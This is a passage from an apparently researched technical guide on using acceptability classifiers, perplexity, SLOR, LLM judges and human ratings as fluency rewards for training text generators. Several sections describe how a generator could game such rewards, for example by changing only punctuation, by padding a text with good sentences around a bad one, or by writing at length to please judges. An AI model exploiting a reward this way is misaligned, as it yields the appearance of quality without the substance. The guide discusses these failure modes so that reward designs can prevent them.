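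Someone who swaps one checkpoint for the other without changing the code therefore gets the reward backwards. "Many evidence was provided", with a true score of 0.18, would earn 0.82, and training would push the generator towards broken sentences without any error message. Generic label names don't prevent this mistake. One CoLA model used default label names instead of the dataset's own until its owner accepted a correction from lewtun, a Hugging Face employee, in *Align label mapping with cola config of glue dataset*. Some CoLA models avoid the problem with a Hugging Face configuration file that names the labels "unacceptable" for 0 and "acceptable" for 1. Whatever the labels are called, scoring ten plainly good and ten plainly bad sentences takes a minute and shows which group scores higher.

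### Differences between training runs

Two scorers with the same encoder, data and settings can also differ, because training processes the sentences in a random order and a different order leads to different final parameters. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) trained 48 BERT-base classifiers on CoLA that differed only in this order, then examined whether they were variants of one solution or separate solutions.

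Their method was to blend two trained models. If θ_A and θ_B are the parameters of the two, the blend is

> θ_α = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B

with α moving from 0 to 1. When the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same "basin". When it rises in between, a barrier separates them. Of the 48 CoLA models, one accounted for all the substantial barriers. That model also did better than every other on sentences from publications outside the training set.

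One outlier is weak evidence for a general link, and Juneja and colleagues say that a second group probably appeared among the CoLA models by chance. The link is clearer on two other tasks, where the models fell into distinct groups. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some models mostly compared the words in the two sentences and ignored their order, so they would treat "The dog scared the cat" as equally good support for "The cat was scared by the dog" and "The dog was scared by the cat". Others took sentence structure into account.

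The experiment suggests training several scorers and comparing them on unfamiliar sources, because the in-domain score may not show which one generalises best. A second run of the same recipe also seems to be a weak check on the first, because 47 of the 48 models lay in the same basin and may well share many of their mistakes.

A single out-of-domain figure also depends a good deal on which publications are held out. Warstadt and colleagues divided CoLA's 23 publications in five other ways, holding out different ones each time, and trained 20 classifiers on each division. In one division, the average MCC fell from 0.357 on familiar sources to 0.195 on the held-out ones. In another, it rose slightly, from 0.243 to 0.267.

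### Word order

A scorer that ignored word order would be easy to exploit. For comparison, Warstadt and colleagues tested a model that added up the numbers representing each word, so "Bo read the book" and "the book read Bo" received the same score. Its in-domain MCC was 0.063, close to chance, and the networks that processed words in sequence did consistently better.

They also built a direct test from 100 combinations of subject, verb and object, each in five orders. Only the normal English order, as in "Bo read the book", counts as acceptable. Their networks learned this order but had more trouble with relations between distant words. Another test used 260 pairs such as "What did John fry?" and "What did John fry the potato?". The networks had to prefer the first sentence, because the second has no gap for "what" to fill. There was no evidence that the networks had learned this kind of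 dependency.

A scorer that detects word-order errors in four-word sentences may still miss two swapped phrases in a thirty-word sentence. The 2018 encoder also had an advantage, because its first training task included detecting shuffled sentences. Word order is worth testing again for each new checkpoint, on sentences as long as the ones the generator writes.

### Dialects and older English

A scorer trained on linguists' examples may give lower scores to other varieties of English. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) rewrote the test sentences of GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks that includes CoLA, in a synthetic form of African American English. Their rules cover eleven grammatical features, including dropped forms of "be" ("We better than before"), missing verb endings ("She study linguistics") and double negatives ("He don't have no camera"). They also swapped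 individual words and spellings.

Three Atlanta speakers of the dialect judged each of 2,556 rewritten pairs. For every rule they checked, the majority accepted more than 91% of the changes. While the task was being designed, the speakers objected to the word "acceptability" because it recalled a long history of outsiders calling their speech improper, so the question became whether the words and their order "make sense".

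RoBERTa-base, trained on ordinary CoLA, had an MCC of 0.563 on the original sentences, 0.557 on versions with changed grammar, and 0.556 on versions with changed grammar and vocabulary. There are reasons to doubt that this drop of 0.007, though it looks reassuring, is enough to show that the classifier is suitable as a reward.

Many of the CoLA sentences changed very little. The rules removed a verb ending in 17% of the sentences, dropped an auxiliary in 15% and doubled a negative in 4%, while word substitutions affected 51%. MCC also changes only when a sentence's predicted label changes. If a sentence scored 0.99 and its dialect version 0.70, the MCC would stay the same, but a generator trained on the score would learn to avoid the dialect. And because each rewritten sentence kept its original label, a general fall in scores would create errors on acceptable sentences and correct errors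 on unacceptable ones, so the two effects could partly cancel out in the MCC.

For the other GLUE tasks, Ziems and colleagues added a test set that speakers of the dialect had checked or rewritten. They did not make one for CoLA because it was unclear how to translate a deliberately ungrammatical standard English sentence into an ungrammatical sentence in another dialect. *AAVENUE* (2024), a later benchmark for the same dialect, criticises fixed rewriting rules as too rigid to generalise well across contexts. The survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) describes versions of GLUE for five dialects, including Indian English, Nigerian English and Colloquial Singaporean English.

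A better test for a reward would take sentences that speakers of both varieties accept in their own form, score the two versions, and measure how often the standard one scores higher and by how much. Training on both versions may then reduce the gap. When Ziems and colleagues trained on standard and rewritten CoLA together, the MCC rose to 0.578 on standard sentences and to 0.565 on the full dialect versions.

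Acceptability classifiers can also reject older English. On a dataset that pairs lines from Shakespeare's plays with modern versions, Krishna and colleagues found that their classifier accepted only 79.1% of the reference sentences, about ten points fewer than on the formality dataset. A generator rewarded both for imitating Shakespeare and for scoring well on such a classifier would face conflicting goals, even if it imitated him perfectly.

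### Tests to run before using the score

Published figures measure how well a scorer performs on CoLA's sentences. A reward has to work on whatever the generator writes, so the remaining tests use generated text.

If the size of the score will matter, calibration is the first thing to test. With a calibrated scorer, for example, about 80% of the sentences scored near 0.8 are acceptable. To measure calibration, developers sort labelled sentences into bands by score, find the gap in each band between the average score and the share of sentences that people accept, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of sentences in its band. If 100 sentences in a band score 0.95 on average and people accept 80 of them, the gap is 0.15.

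A common correction divides both logits by a constant T, chosen on labelled data. With T = 2, the earlier example moves from 0.18 to about 0.32. The correction never changes which of two sentences scores higher, so it has no effect when only the top-scoring output is kept. It matters when the score is added to other rewards or has to pass a fixed threshold such as 0.95.

TextAttack's *roberta-base-CoLA* was trained on inputs of up to 128 tokens, but its supplied tokenizer accepts 512. A 400-token passage will therefore get a score without any warning, although the model never trained on anything that long. Dale and colleagues cut the input at 512 tokens, so any text after that point has no effect on the score.

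tau-eval instead splits a text into sentences, scores each one and takes the average. This suits a scorer trained on single sentences, but an average can bury a bad one. Nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.05 average 0.89. The lowest sentence score, or the number of sentences below a threshold, would reveal the fault.

The wrapper code around a model needs its own test. tau-eval tokenizes text without adding the start marker, although RoBERTa's output layer normally takes its input from that position. The first word ends up there instead, which may shift the scores. A simple check is to score the same sentences with and without the marker and compare the results. The code also skips empty texts, so a generator's empty outputs would not lower its average score over the remaining ones.

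Punctuation and spacing can matter in the same way. Before scoring, Dale and colleagues remove any space that precedes a full stop, comma or question mark, because many datasets include these spaces. A user should score the same sentence with and without such spaces, with and without its final full stop, and in lower case. If the score changes much, a generator could earn reward by changing only punctuation, spacing or capitalization. The user should also compare fragments such as "At six" with their full-sentence versions, since CoLA has so few fragments.

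Real failures are better than invented ones for testing whether a scorer catches repetition. The restaurant-review rewrites stored in the repository of Dale and colleagues include "worst place coming coming coming coming coming coming" and "not a a a a". A scorer should give both a low score. Repetition of whole sentences is harder to catch. A scorer that rates sentences one at a time and averages the results cannot catch it, because a good sentence printed ten times gets the same score as the sentence printed once.

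Shuffling sentences of the length the generator produces tests whether the classifier is sensitive to word order at that length. The score should fall when two neighbouring words are swapped, when two phrases are swapped, and when the whole sentence is put in random order. Someone has to check the shuffled sentences, because a swap can produce another acceptable sentence, as when "the dog" and "the cat" trade places.

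The most informative test uses a few hundred of the generator's own outputs, labelled by people who have not seen the scores. Modern generators make few obvious errors, so many of the outputs a classifier rejects may be acceptable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are unacceptable and the scorer performs like classifier B in the table, rejecting two thirds of bad sentences and one in fourteen good ones. It will reject about 33 bad outputs and 68 good ones, so two thirds of its rejections will be mistakes, even though its accuracy on CoLA was 85%.

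Small samples also make the estimated error rate imprecise. If a scorer passes 15 of 50 unacceptable outputs, its true error rate on such outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. Since unacceptable outputs are rare, it helps to collect extra ones, for instance by sampling from the generator at settings that make its word choices more random.

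## Comparing the score with human ratings and with other measures of fluency

An acceptability score works as a fluency reward only if texts that readers rate higher also tend to score higher. To test this, researchers collect human ratings of many texts and compute a correlation coefficient between the ratings and the scores. The coefficient is 1 if the two rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls perfectly as the other rises. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two follow a straight line, while Spearman's measures only how similarly they rank the texts.

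Researchers can compare scores with ratings text by text, or average both for each system and compare the averages. Averaging removes much of the noise, so system-level correlations are usually higher. But a reward scores one output at a time, which makes text-level correlations more relevant here.

### Acceptability scores against human ratings

Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, directly compared automatic and human ratings of 14 systems for Russian detoxification, the task of rewriting an abusive sentence in neutral language without changing its content. They had no Russian version of CoLA, so they trained a classifier to tell real sentences from copies in which they had randomly replaced, deleted or shuffled words. Ten to twelve people judged each sentence, and an output counted as fluent if it was no less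 fluent than the original. The classifier's scores had almost no correlation with these judgements (0.015).

People judged 89% of the human-written rewrites fluent, but the classifier gave these rewrites an average score of 0.78, lower than the average for 12 of the 14 systems. One team had trained its system partly on artificial sentences with very high automatic scores. The classifier gave that system's outputs an average of 0.96, but people judged only 24% of them fluent.

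Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer*, then replaced the classifier with one trained on the acceptability corpus RuCoLA. On the same competition's ratings of 850 test sentences, the Spearman correlation for fluency rose from −0.011 to 0.354. They also changed the encoder from BERT to RoBERTa, so the new labels may not account for the whole gain. Still, RuCoLA's training sentences, nearly all of them linguists' examples, seem to have prepared the classifier for machine-written text much better than randomly damaged sentences did. For English, Dementieva and colleagues kept a RoBERTa classifier trained on CoLA, saying it already correlated highly with human judgements.

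The classifier's scores have a real but weak correlation of 0.354 with how people rank the outputs. The square of this correlation is 0.125, so the scores account for about an eighth of the variation in the rankings.

Other researchers have combined an acceptability score with further measures. GRUEN, which Zhu and Bhat (2020) introduced in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*, starts with a grammaticality score for a text of n sentences:

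> grammaticality = (1/n) · Σ ( lᵢ + gᵢ )

Here gᵢ is the acceptability score that a CoLA-trained BERT gives to sentence i, and lᵢ is a likelihood score, based on how well BERT can guess each word of the sentence from the others. GRUEN then subtracts points for sentences that largely repeat each other and for neighbouring sentences on unrelated subjects, and adds a score for sensible sentence order. Zhu and Bhat compared the total with human ratings on seven datasets:

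| Texts | Number | What people rated | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 350 | Grammar | 0.65 |
| Compressed sentences and short paragraphs | 2,955 | Grammar | 0.50 |
| Hotel dialogue | 875 | Naturalness | 0.44 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 2,086 | Grammar | 0.43 |
| News summaries (TAC-2011) | 4,488 | Readability | 0.40 |
| Restaurant dialogue | 1,181 | Naturalness | 0.24 |
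| Dialogue replies (BAGEL) | 404 | Naturalness | 0.22 |

Averaging can make a measure look much better. On the TAC-2011 summaries, the text-level correlation was 0.40, but the system-level correlation across the 51 summarisers was 0.87. A measure that is good at picking the better of two systems can therefore still be poor at picking the better of two summaries.

When Zhu and Bhat removed parts of GRUEN, the grammaticality part alone accounted for most of the agreement with grammar ratings. They tested that part as a whole, so the experiment does not show how much the acceptability score and the likelihood each contributed. Their examples suggest that the two detect different faults. They credit the likelihood with detecting "Mr Erik Meldik said the." and the CoLA labels with detecting "Orellana shown red card for throwing grass at Sergio Busquets." However, the second example would be natural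 as a headline.

*RoMe* (Rony, Kovriguina and colleagues, 2022) offers a little evidence about the acceptability score's separate contribution. Its measure of overall quality combines similarity in meaning to a reference text, similarity in sentence structure, and the output of a CoLA-trained BERT. On 100 dialogue utterances, adding the acceptability score to the other two raised the Spearman correlation with human judgement from 0.691 to 0.701. With so few utterances, a gain of 0.01 could easily be chance. The human judgement also concerned quality in general, and the two similarity scores already capture some of an output's fluency because they compare it with a good reference.

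The classifier in RoMe detected crude repetition. It gave "Elon Musk has founded Tesla Motors" a score of 0.96 and "Elon elon elon elon founded tesla tesla tesla" a score of 0.17. But when Rony and colleagues altered sentences, for instance by swapping adjectives or replacing words with "AAA", the full RoMe measure correlated with fluency ratings at only 0.15 to 0.25.

### Likelihood and perplexity

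A language model's probabilities need no acceptability labels, so they are available in any language that has a language model. They also apply to each word separately, whereas an acceptability classifier normally needs the complete sentence. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* uses these probabilities to reward each word as the generator produces it. It weights fluency at 0.5, style at 2.0 and content at 1.0.

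The drawback is that the reward favours predictable text, so a generator would usually get a higher reward for "He is a citizen of France" than for "He is a citizen of Tuvalu", even if the man is from Tuvalu. Repetition can also raise the reward, because a language model assigns a higher probability to a phrase that has just appeared.

Perplexity's correlation with human ratings varies between tasks. On the 2,955 compressed texts in the table above, Kann and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.325 between fluency ratings and perplexity from a model trained on news. They reversed the sign so that a positive figure means agreement. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity on detoxified sentences and on sentences rewritten from positive to negative or the reverse. The correlations for GPT-2 ranged from −0.11 to 0.17 across English,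 Hindi and Bengali. Training GPT-2 further on text in the target style raised the correlation for English sentiment rewriting only from 0.13 to 0.14.

Part of the difference probably comes from the texts. The compressions included broken sentences such as "Even $15 was The HSUS.", which almost any measure can tell from a good sentence. Most of the rewrites that Mukherjee and colleagues used came from GPT-3.5 and other large language models, which seldom write anything so broken. When all the texts are of similar quality, small differences and disagreements between raters make up most of the variation, and correlations fall. Kann and colleagues also found lower correlations when they looked at one compression system at a time. The low correlations still matter for reward design, because a modern generator already produces text like these rewrites, and the reward has to tell its better outputs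 from its worse ones.

A measure's scale also affects its correlation with human ratings. Average log-probability per word ranks sentences exactly as perplexity does, but its Pearson correlation with the ratings of the compressions was 0.403, compared with 0.325 for perplexity. Perplexity is an exponential, so it stretches differences between bad sentences. A fall from 1,000 to 900 counts as much as a fall from 120 to 20. A generator rewarded for low perplexity could therefore gain more by slightly improving a few very bad sentences than by repairing an awkward one. Taking the logarithm avoids this. Logacheva and colleagues chose an acceptability classifier over perplexity partly because its score runs from 0 to 1, which makes it easier to combine with measures of style and content.

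A bigger language model is not always a better judge of a sentence. Wang, Kelly and Reitter (2019), in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, predicted how native speakers would rate 744 sentences from essays by learners of English. A model that predicts each word from only the three before it reached a Pearson correlation of 0.528, and the best neural network reached 0.527. Both results relied on a correction for spelling:

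> corrected score = score^( m + α )

In this formula, m is the number of misspelled words and α is a constant, set at 1.3 for the three-word model. A sentence with a score of 0.8 falls to 0.75 if it has no misspellings and to 0.48 if it has two. CoLA's categories of error do not include spelling mistakes, so counting them separately may usefully supplement an acceptability score when a generator misspells words.

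### SLOR

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, removes the part of a sentence's improbability that comes from rare words. For a sentence S of |S| words,

> SLOR(S) = (1/|S|) · ( ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S) )

Here p_M(S) is the probability the language model gives the sentence, and p_u(S) is the product of its words' overall frequencies, ignoring order and context. A high SLOR means that the sentence is much more probable under the model than its word frequencies alone would imply. Dividing by length keeps the score from being biased toward short sentences.

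With invented but plausible numbers, the citizens of France and Tuvalu come out like this:

| Sentence | ln p_M | ln p_u | Perplexity | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is a citizen of France | −18 | −36 | 20 | 3.0 |
| He is a citizen of Tuvalu | −24 | −42 | 55 | 3.0 |
| He is a citizen France of | −30 | −36 | 148 | 1.0 |

"Tuvalu" lowers the second sentence's values by six points in both columns of logarithms. Subtracting one column from the other cancels this change, so SLOR stays the same even though perplexity nearly triples. The third sentence has the same words as the first, so word frequencies don't explain its low probability, and its SLOR drops.

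On the compressed texts, SLOR had a Pearson correlation of 0.454 with human ratings, slightly higher than ROUGE-L's 0.429. ROUGE-L measures overlap with three to five human-written compressions, whereas SLOR needs no human-written text for comparison. Kann and colleagues also tried a version of SLOR based on pieces of words. Its correlation was 0.437, which was not statistically significantly different from the original version's, and its language model took about 12 hours to train instead of five days.

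GRUEN's Pearson correlation on these texts was 0.52. This is the closest result to a direct comparison between SLOR and a measure containing an acceptability score, but the comparison is uneven. GRUEN uses BERT, a stronger model than the one behind SLOR, and Zhu and Bhat tuned GRUEN's settings to agree with human ratings. It is therefore unclear how much CoLA's labels contributed to the difference.

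SLOR corrects for rare words but not for rare messages, so "The man bit the dog" will normally have a lower SLOR than "The dog bit the man", even though the second sentence contains the same words and is no more fluent. Used as a reward, SLOR could also encourage a generator to use words that are rare in general but nearly certain in context. For example, "Faso" is rare overall but almost inevitable after "Burkina", so a generator could raise its SLOR by mentioning Burkina Faso.

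Dividing by length isn't best for every kind of text either. On the learners' sentences, Wang and colleagues got better results by subtracting word frequency without dividing by length. Perhaps learners make more mistakes in longer sentences, and raters count the mistakes.

### A language model as judge

A developer can also prompt a large language model to rate a text's fluency. This requires no training, and the developer can specify in the prompt what to consider, such as the preceding conversation, and what to ignore, such as whether the text is true. The model can also generate reasons for a rating, which helps developers find out what went wrong.

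Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B rate the rewritten sentences and compared the results with human ratings:

| Measure | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Detoxification, English | Detoxification, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

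These are Pearson correlations for fluency. GPT-4 clearly beat perplexity on sentiment rewriting but did no better on Hindi detoxification. Its ratings matched people's much more closely on style than on fluency, with a correlation of 0.92 for style on English sentiment rewriting. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test an acceptability classifier, so their experiment does not show how such a classifier compares with GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may well do better.

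Language models used as judges are less stable than a downloaded acceptability classifier, which always gives the same sentence the same score. In *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, a survey of measures that need no human-written reference text, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) report that slight changes to the instructions can alter judges' ratings. They also report that judges tend to prefer longer texts, so a generator trained on these ratings would learn to be wordy. Many judges are commercial models that their owners update frequently. An update during training would change the reward, and later researchers could not repeat the experiment.

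The other difficulty with using a judge is the amount of computation. A training run with 2,000 updates and 512 outputs per update needs about a million ratings. A classifier the size of RoBERTa can supply them on one graphics processor, while a judge may be as large as the generator or larger. And if the judge rates on a scale of 1 to 5, many outputs will tie at 4 or 5, so the training algorithm can't use the ratings to rank them.

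### Human ratings

Human ratings are the standard for all these measures, but people disagree considerably about fluency. For the compressed texts, the raters' agreement was 0.337 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logacheva and colleagues measured agreement of 0.394 among crowd workers and 0.463 among experts. With three workers per sentence, about 10% of the final labels were wrong, and with ten, the error rate for fluency could still reach 6%.

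This disagreement limits how closely any measure can match human ratings. If half the variation in the average ratings is noise, even a measure that captured fluency perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with them. On the learners' sentences, individual crowd workers' ratings had correlations of between 0.440 and 0.485 with the average of all five, so the three-word model, at 0.528, matched the average better than a typical single rater did. A linguist's ratings had a correlation of 0.753. Given these figures, GRUEN's correlation of 0.50 on the compressed texts looks respectable.

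Raters also answer different questions in different studies. They may judge whether a native speaker would have written the sentence, whether its grammar is correct, or whether a rewrite is at least as fluent as its source. In the Russian study, raters were told to ignore punctuation and capitalisation mistakes, so a classifier that penalised a missing comma would have agreed less with their ratings, even though the mistake was real.

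People can't rate every output during training, but developers can train a model on a smaller set of human ratings and use its score as the reward. Ito and colleagues mention SummEval, which has fluency ratings of machine-written summaries, and a collection of ratings of corrected learner sentences. Labels like these come closer to what a fluency reward needs than CoLA's do, because people were rating the fluency of generated text. They are expensive, however, and a model trained on one kind of text may not transfer to another. In Zhu and Bhat's tests, SUM-QE, a model trained on ratings of news summaries, had a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with grammar ratings of other news summaries, but only 0.09 to 0.23 with ratings of the naturalness of dialogue.

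### Cruder signals

In languages without a suitable classifier, researchers sometimes measure fluency by an output's overlap with a human-written reference. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a project on detoxification in several languages, uses chrF, which counts the short character sequences that the output shares with the reference. MELA, the multilingual acceptability collection, covers all of the project's languages, but the researchers kept chrF to stay consistent with earlier work, while acknowledging that it only coarsely approximates fluency. In the Russian competition, for example, copying the abusive sentence unchanged earned a chrF of 0.56, nearly as high as the best systems' 0.57.

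The Chinese company DeepSeek used an even simpler signal in 2025 for DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. An earlier version, trained by reinforcement learning alone, often mixed languages in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward:

> reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is the fraction of the model's words that are in the user's language. If the user asked in English and 170 of 200 words are in English, the reward is 0.85. DeepSeek added this number directly to the reward for correct answers. In a comparison, including the language-consistency reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer to read reasoning in one language. The reward ignores grammar, so a shuffled English sentence earns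 the full amount. It suited DeepSeek's purpose because words in the wrong language are easy to count.

### How the measures compare

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a benchmark for detoxification in nine languages, notes that researchers have not yet agreed on an automatic evaluation that correlates strongly with human judgement. The choice of a fluency reward depends on the type of text as well as on these correlations. An acceptability score is a reasonable choice for single English sentences in standard prose, where it takes little compute, is repeatable and is less biased towards common words than perplexity. Its advantages are smaller for dialogue, long passages or languages without an acceptability corpus.

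| Measure | Cost | Unit scored | Languages | Sensitivity to meaning | Known biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability score | Low | Sentence | Those with a labelled corpus | Notices some clashes of meaning; ignores truth and relevance | May mark down fragments, dialects and older English |
| Perplexity | Low to moderate | Word, sentence or document | Any with a language model | Prefers likely messages | Common words, predictable or repeated text |
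| SLOR | As perplexity, plus word counts | Usually a sentence | Any with a language model | Prefers likely messages | Rare words in set phrases |
| Judge model | High | Sentence or document | Many, with uneven quality | High, though instructions can narrow it | Longer texts, wording of the instructions |
| Human ratings | Highest | Sentence or document | Any with available readers | High, and often mixed up with fluency | Raters' own dialects, wording of the question |
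| Language consistency | Almost none | Whole reasoning text | Any that software can identify | None | Against quotations and borrowed words |

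## Building a reward from the score and training a generator on it

Before training a generator on an acceptability score, a designer has to decide which number to use as the reward, how to handle texts with several sentences, and how to weigh acceptability against content and style. Each decision can change which of two outputs gets the higher reward, even with the same scorer.

### Probability, log-probability, logit or pass mark

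The obvious reward is the acceptability score itself. Designers can also use its natural logarithm, its logit, or a pass mark that gives 1 to any score above a threshold and 0 to the rest. The logit of a score is ln( score / (1 − score) ), which equals the difference z₁ − z₀ between the classifier's two outputs. Apart from the ties that a pass mark creates, all four rank outputs the same way, so the choice hardly matters for picking the highest-scoring output, but it does matter in training. Under a KL penalty, the optimal generator multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp( r/β ), so the size of the gap between two rewards matters as well as which one is higher.

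The table below shows how many times more often the optimal generator would produce the better of two outputs when the base model assigns them equal probability and β = 1.

| Scores of the two outputs | Probability | Log-probability | Logit | Pass mark at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.10 | 1.09 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 2.2 | 9 | 81 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 10 | 1 |

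No reader would notice the difference between sentences scored 0.99 and 0.999, and the scorer probably can't measure it reliably. But a generator trained on logits would still learn to favor the higher-scoring sentence by a factor of ten. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) object to raw logits for this reason in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* and derive the logarithm of the score as the alternative.

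Their argument starts from a goal, which is a generator that writes like the base model but produces only good outputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability of output y, given that it is good, is proportional to p₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y). With β = 1, the optimal generator under a KL penalty has these probabilities if

> r(x, y) = ln P(good | x, y)

For a scorer trained on yes/no labels, P(good | x, y) is the acceptability score. The trained generator behaves as if it drew outputs from the base model and kept each one with a probability equal to its score. Other values of β raise the score to the power 1/β, which makes the selection stricter when β is below 1 and looser when it is above 1.

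Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on reward models trained on pairs of answers, where the reward of a reference answer must be subtracted first. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, then judged it with evaluators not used in training. With raw rewards, quality fell once the generator was far from the base model. The transformed rewards did better at every distance. The experiments did not involve acceptability, but the explanation, that further gains in reward stop being useful once an output is good enough, should also apply there.

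The logarithm can penalize scoring errors too heavily at the low end of the scale. A score of 0.9 becomes −0.1, while 0.0001 becomes −9.2. If the scorer wrongly gives 0.0001 to a good headline or a sentence in another dialect, no plausible gain in content can make up for the penalty. Treating every score below 0.01 as 0.01 keeps the logarithm from falling below −4.6.

A pass/fail reward treats all scores below the threshold the same. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* uses a cut-off of 0.95 for evaluation. If a designer used that cut-off as a reward, sentences scoring 0.02 and 0.94 would both receive zero, so a generator whose outputs all failed would get no signal about which ones came close.

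The reward can also compare the output with its source. In *Keep It Private*, Bao and Carpuat (2024) trained generators to rewrite Reddit comments so that software could no longer identify the author. Their acceptability reward is 1 if a CoLA-trained classifier gives the comment and its rewrite the same label, and 0 otherwise. The generator can therefore keep a writer's informal English without losing reward, even if the classifier rejects it. But it also loses reward for repairing a broken sentence, because the repaired version gets a different label.

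### Texts of several sentences

Reddit comments often run to several sentences. If the designer scores each sentence separately, the reward depends on how they pool the scores. For the earlier text with nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.89, the geometric average (the exponential of the average log-score) is 0.73, and the minimum is 0.05.

Under either average, a generator can raise its reward by adding good sentences instead of fixing a bad one. Ten more sentences at 0.98 would lift the ordinary average from 0.89 to 0.93. Using the minimum prevents this but discourages long texts, since the scorer could make a mistake on any extra sentence. If a scorer wrongly rejects one good sentence in fourteen, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one sentence in 52% of perfectly good ten-sentence texts. The minimum also depends only on the lowest-scoring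 sentence, so improving any other sentence doesn't raise the reward.

Scoring the whole text at once keeps each sentence in context and avoids having to choose a rule for combining sentence scores. But CoLA contains only single sentences, so the classifier wasn't trained on passages. For outputs of two or three sentences, the geometric average of the sentence scores seems a reasonable compromise. If the text is split into sentences, a generator could learn to leave out full stops, so the splitting code needs to be checked on real outputs.

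### Adding, multiplying and gating

Many reward designs follow a formula that Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2020 for evaluation, not training. They wanted one number for the quality of a style-transfer system. For n test sentences,

> J = (1/n) · Σ ACC(x) · SIM(x) · FL(x)

ACC is 1 if a style classifier assigns the rewrite to the target style and 0 otherwise. SIM measures similarity in meaning. FL is 1 if the CoLA-trained classifier accepts the rewrite and 0 otherwise. A rewrite that fails on either style or acceptability therefore contributes nothing.

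Krishna and colleagues wanted to replace averaging each measure over the whole test set and then combining the averages. Only three of the 23 papers they surveyed combined the measures sentence by sentence. To show the problem with combining averages, they built a system that either copies its input, which preserves meaning, or returns a random sentence in the target style. On formal and informal English, the geometric mean of its three averages was 58.9, slightly above two published systems at 58.7 and 58.5. Its J was only 7.3, against 20.0 and 18.6 for the published systems, because few of its outputs had both the right style and the right meaning.

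A reward scores each output separately, so it avoids the averaging problem. The designer still has to choose whether to add or multiply the scores. The following example and its scores are invented. The task is to make this complaint formal: "wifi's been dead since tuesday and nobody picks up the phone".

| Candidate | Rewrite | Style | Similarity | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, faithful | The wireless connection is not working since Tuesday and nobody answers the telephone. | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
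| B, fluent but vague | We have experienced a problem with the service. | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| C, broken | The wireless connection since Tuesday not functioning and the telephone nobody answers it. | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Four ways of combining the scores give these rewards:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.683 |
| Average with acceptability counted twice | 0.750 | 0.845 | 0.563 |
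| Product | 0.486 | 0.423 | 0.171 |
| Style × similarity, or zero if acceptability is below 0.5 | 0.810 | 0.428 | 0 |

Someone who needs the internet connection repaired would want the company to receive A. A's plain average is only slightly higher than B's, and B scores higher once acceptability is weighted about 3% more than each of the other two terms. In a sum, a high score on one property can offset a low score on another, and B's near-perfect acceptability offsets the missing information.

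The product is more robust here, but B wins again if the designer raises acceptability to a power above about 1.28 before multiplying. The gate gives A the clearest lead because acceptability above 0.5 adds nothing to the reward, but that lead depends entirely on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, A and C would both get zero and B would win.

Multiplying scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give this sum a probabilistic interpretation. If each score is the probability that a text is good in one respect, and the judgements are independent given the text, the product is the probability that it is good in every respect. In their example, one answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 for two properties, and another has 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the logits gives the two answers equal scores, whereas adding the logarithms makes the first answer 1.8 times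 as likely, other things being equal. The interpretation fits a style classifier and an acceptability scorer fairly well. It fits similarity less well, because a similarity of 0.9 between two sentences' numerical representations doesn't mean a 90% chance that the meaning was preserved.

In a weighted sum of logarithms, the weights act as exponents. Bao and Carpuat give weight 3 to hiding the author's style, 2 to similarity of meaning, 1 to a separate fluency term and 1 to the acceptability agreement. Halving the similarity therefore lowers the reward as much as cutting the fluency term to a quarter.

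*Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) multiplies its rewards for simplicity, fluency and retained content, because the product drops sharply when any one of them does. It also adds "guardrails", yes/no checks that reduce the whole reward to zero if failed. Early in training, multiplying gives little guidance to a generator that starts out bad at everything, because better fluency barely raises the reward while the content score is near zero.

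### One training step

Suppose a generator has just produced A, B and C for the complaint, and the reward is the product. Policy-gradient algorithms, which include most of the methods in this section, would then adjust the generator roughly as follows.

The algorithm averages the three rewards, which gives 0.360, and subtracts this baseline from each. The differences, called advantages, are +0.126 for A, +0.063 for B and −0.189 for C. It then changes the generator's parameters by

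> η · Σⱼ ( Rⱼ − R̄ ) · ∇ ln p(yⱼ|x)

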